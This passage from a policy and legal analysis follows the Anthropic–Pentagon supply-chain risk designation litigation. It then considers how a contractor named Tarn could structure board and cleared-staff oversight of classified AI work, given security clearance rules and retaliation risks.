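The two courts also assessed the technical risk differently. Michael's memo had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during a war, but the government produced no evidence of this and later dropped the claim. Lin concluded that officials had misunderstood how the model works, and noted that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new version before approving it. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the appeals court thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates.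 Judge Neomi Rao also complained at the May hearing that Claude is "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both points are true of every AI developer's models. I find Lin's account of the risk more convincing, but companies have to plan around the appeals court's ruling.

National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reports that Lin's permanent injunction covers one designation but the other remains in force, so the Pentagon can still make contractors remove Claude from the work they do for it.

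Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13. A week later, 17 former national security officials filed a brief supporting Anthropic, arguing that Hegseth had announced his decision before finding reasons for it (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On November 18, the government opposed the request (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

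### What Anthropic's open refusal shows

Anthropic could refuse in public because the disputed terms were not classified. Amodei could explain his reasons, and judges could read his emails to Michael. Former judges, retired officers and employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs supporting Anthropic. Anthropic still lost its Pentagon business, and OpenAI signed its own classified agreement on the day of the deadline. Anthropic estimated that the full restrictions would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The government still kept discussing joint work on Mythos, Anthropic's newer model, so an excluded supplier may keep some bargaining power if its technology is good enough.

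The dispute also shows a risk for companies that rely on trained refusals instead of contract terms. Under the appeals court's reading, those refusals are a form of manipulation that can justify excluding the supplier. A company should ask the agency to list the refusals it accepts and agree that they are not grounds for exclusion. The agency might refuse, or a later secretary might argue that a contract can't waive a national security power. But the list would at least make it harder for officials to claim that a refusal surprised them.

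The part of the case about the overseas operation is especially relevant to overseers. According to Michael, an unnamed Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in the operation while talking to a software supplier. The court record doesn't show what the executive was worried about. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic didn't object to that use, and Michael identified nothing the company had done to stop it. Michael still cited the question in his memo as a reason to distrust Anthropic, and the appeals court counted the episode in the Pentagon's favor.

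Asking how an agency uses a model is the most basic part of oversight. If a question can count as evidence of disloyalty, executives will discourage people from asking. Tarn could reduce this risk by naming in the contract the people who may ask about use, the officials who must answer, and the channel for their communication. The contract should also state that asking a question is not a refusal to perform.

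### Objecting inside a secret project

The Anthropic case can't show what would happen if Tarn's two read-in directors objected to something inside their program. The directors couldn't publish a statement or show the evidence to colleagues, and disclosing it could be a crime. If the agency quietly gave way, or removed the people who objected, the public would never learn of it.

Anthropic had a Top Secret facility clearance, which it received after 18 months of vetting, but it couldn't see what officials asked Claude to do or the risk score that the government version of Claude gave each request. The company was disputing what the Pentagon might do in the future, and it had no evidence from inside a project.

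Going to court would also be harder. The contractors developing the A-12, the Navy's canceled stealth aircraft, claimed that the government had caused their delays by withholding what it knew about stealth technology. Courts couldn't examine that claim without exposing state secrets. In 2011 the Supreme Court left both sides where they stood when the suit was filed, so the companies couldn't collect damages and the government couldn't recover the $1.35 billion it sought. If a contract's very existence is secret, courts may refuse to hear the case at all. Tarn should therefore avoid any exit right that depends on proving classified facts to a judge.

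A researcher or director can take classified evidence to the Pentagon's inspector general, who has staff with security clearances. Federal law bars defense contractors from retaliating against employees who report serious wrongdoing or a danger to public safety, though different rules apply to intelligence work. But the law may not protect a director who isn't an employee, or someone who reports that a model is unreliable but not dangerous.

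### Who decides whether overseers keep their access

The government can withdraw an overseer's access as well as grant it. *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) concerned Thomas Egan, a laborer who lost his job at a Trident submarine base because the Navy denied him a clearance. The Supreme Court ruled 5–3 that the board hearing federal employees' appeals could check the Navy's procedures but could not decide whether the denial was justified. The Court held that nobody has a right to a clearance and that predicting whether someone might reveal secrets is the executive branch's responsibility.

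Judges have applied *Egan* widely, but they disagree about claims that the government withdrew a clearance for an unconstitutional reason. In December 2025, a federal judge temporarily blocked the Trump administration from revoking whistleblower lawyer Mark Zaid's clearance without the usual individual review. A contractor's employee can normally get written reasons and a hearing before losing a clearance for good. But a suspension takes effect immediately, and an agency can leave someone's clearance in place but remove her from a compartmented project by deciding that she no longer needs the information.

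The government can also act against a whole company. On April 9, 2025, President Trump revoked any clearance held by Chris Krebs, a former head of the government's cybersecurity agency who had publicly defended the security of the 2020 election. The same order suspended, pending a review, the clearances of other people at SentinelOne, where Krebs was then an executive. SentinelOne said that fewer than ten employees held clearances and that it expected no material effect on its business. Krebs resigned a week later.

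SentinelOne's employees lost their access because of past statements by a colleague, Chris Krebs, though nobody had accused them of mishandling secrets. The case is good evidence that the government can quickly remove access from every cleared person at a company. But Krebs had not objected to a project, so the case is weak evidence that agencies punish overseers who do. I know of no public case in which an agency withdrew a director's clearance for asking awkward questions.

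The threat of losing a clearance could influence directors even if no agency ever revokes one. A former official may need his clearance for consulting work or another board seat, so he could lose those as well as his place on Tarn's committee. A safety researcher who works only on classified projects could lose her job. People who depend on their clearances may be slower to object. It would help to choose some directors whose careers don't depend heavily on a clearance, and to guarantee cleared safety staff an equivalent job on unclassified work if they lose theirs.

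The security rules make the problem worse. If the agency suspends someone who must hold a clearance, such as the chair of the board, it could endanger the company's facility clearance and its own project. Suspending a safety director or researcher carries no such risk, so at Tarn the agency could remove the safety chair without interrupting the project.

Tarn could change that through the contract. If an overseer lost access for any reason, Tarn would deliver no new version of the model until the agency approved a replacement from a list agreed in advance. The agency could still remove someone it had good reason to distrust, and wouldn't have to explain why. Tarn's quarterly report to uncleared directors should also give the number of overseers who lost access and whether the company or the government removed them. If the government removed two in one quarter, the board could delay renewing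 the contract until it understood more.

### Who should have the last word

Hegseth and Michael think that a company should have no say over how the military lawfully uses its products. The Pentagon also claims the right to decide what its AI tools can safely do, as Judge Lin noted in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. Michael welcomed the September ruling because "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command". On this view, elected leaders and the officials who answer to them should make military decisions, with inspectors general and Congress as a check. Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government, allows in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a company "may criticize the government and decline its business", but he objects to a company that keeps supplying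 the government while retaining control over lawful military uses.

One view is that suitable cleared people inside the company are enough to oversee classified work, so the whole board doesn't need to know the secret. OpenAI's position comes closest to this view, because it relies on its own safeguards and cleared researchers. Defense contractors such as Lockheed Martin also trust cleared directors to review work that the rest of the board can't see.

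Others think a company should decline any work that its governing bodies can't examine. The Google employees who asked their chief executive to refuse classified work went further and opposed even projects that some directors might be able to review. Some universities have long followed a similar rule. Stanford doesn't accept secret research, and MIT does its classified research at Lincoln Laboratory rather than on its main campus. Their main reason is that scholars should be able to publish and criticize each other's work, but a board could adopt the same rule because it can't supervise work that is hidden from it. Anthropic, by contrast, accepted classified work without seeing how officials used Claude, and refused only two particular uses.

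Thayer and the people who would decline work that can't be examined are closer than the public argument suggests, because both accept that a company may refuse a contract before signing it. The threat to use the Defense Production Act conflicts with both positions, because using the Act would take that choice away.

They disagree about who should oversee a project after the company signs. Suppose an agency offers Tarn a compartmented project and will give access to one researcher but no directors. People who think cleared staff are enough might accept if the researcher could reach someone with the power to act. Those who want the company's governing bodies to examine the work would refuse. The number of people given access would hardly matter to Michael and Hegseth because, in their view, the government will oversee the project.

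The case for government oversight is strongest for operational decisions, such as whether to search a particular boat. Voters can't remove Tarn's directors, who may know little about the operation. There is weaker evidence that government overseers catch abuses in time. Congress exposed SHAMROCK, the secret collection of telegrams, but only after 30 years. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general, including the Pentagon's. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors. The evidence is mixed on whether the government can judge if a model works. The Pentagon tests each new version of Claude, which suggests expertise, but the memo behind the designation contained a basic factual error about deployed models.

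The best argument for relying on cleared insiders is that a few people with access can find faults that nobody outside could. But Anthropic's experience shows that a company can have a high facility clearance and still see nothing of how officials use its model. Cleared committees at defense contractors have a mixed record even on financial losses, and no public evidence shows how often OpenAI's cleared researchers have found or stopped a problem. The argument also depends on the government leaving the insiders in place.

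A company that declines work it can't supervise avoids responsibility for it, but may not protect anyone else. The Pentagon replaced Anthropic with several competitors within months, and a replacement could be less careful. If several leading developers all refused work they couldn't supervise, an agency that wanted the best models would have a reason to grant more access. Each developer has negotiated alone until now, so nobody knows whether the Pentagon would agree to that.
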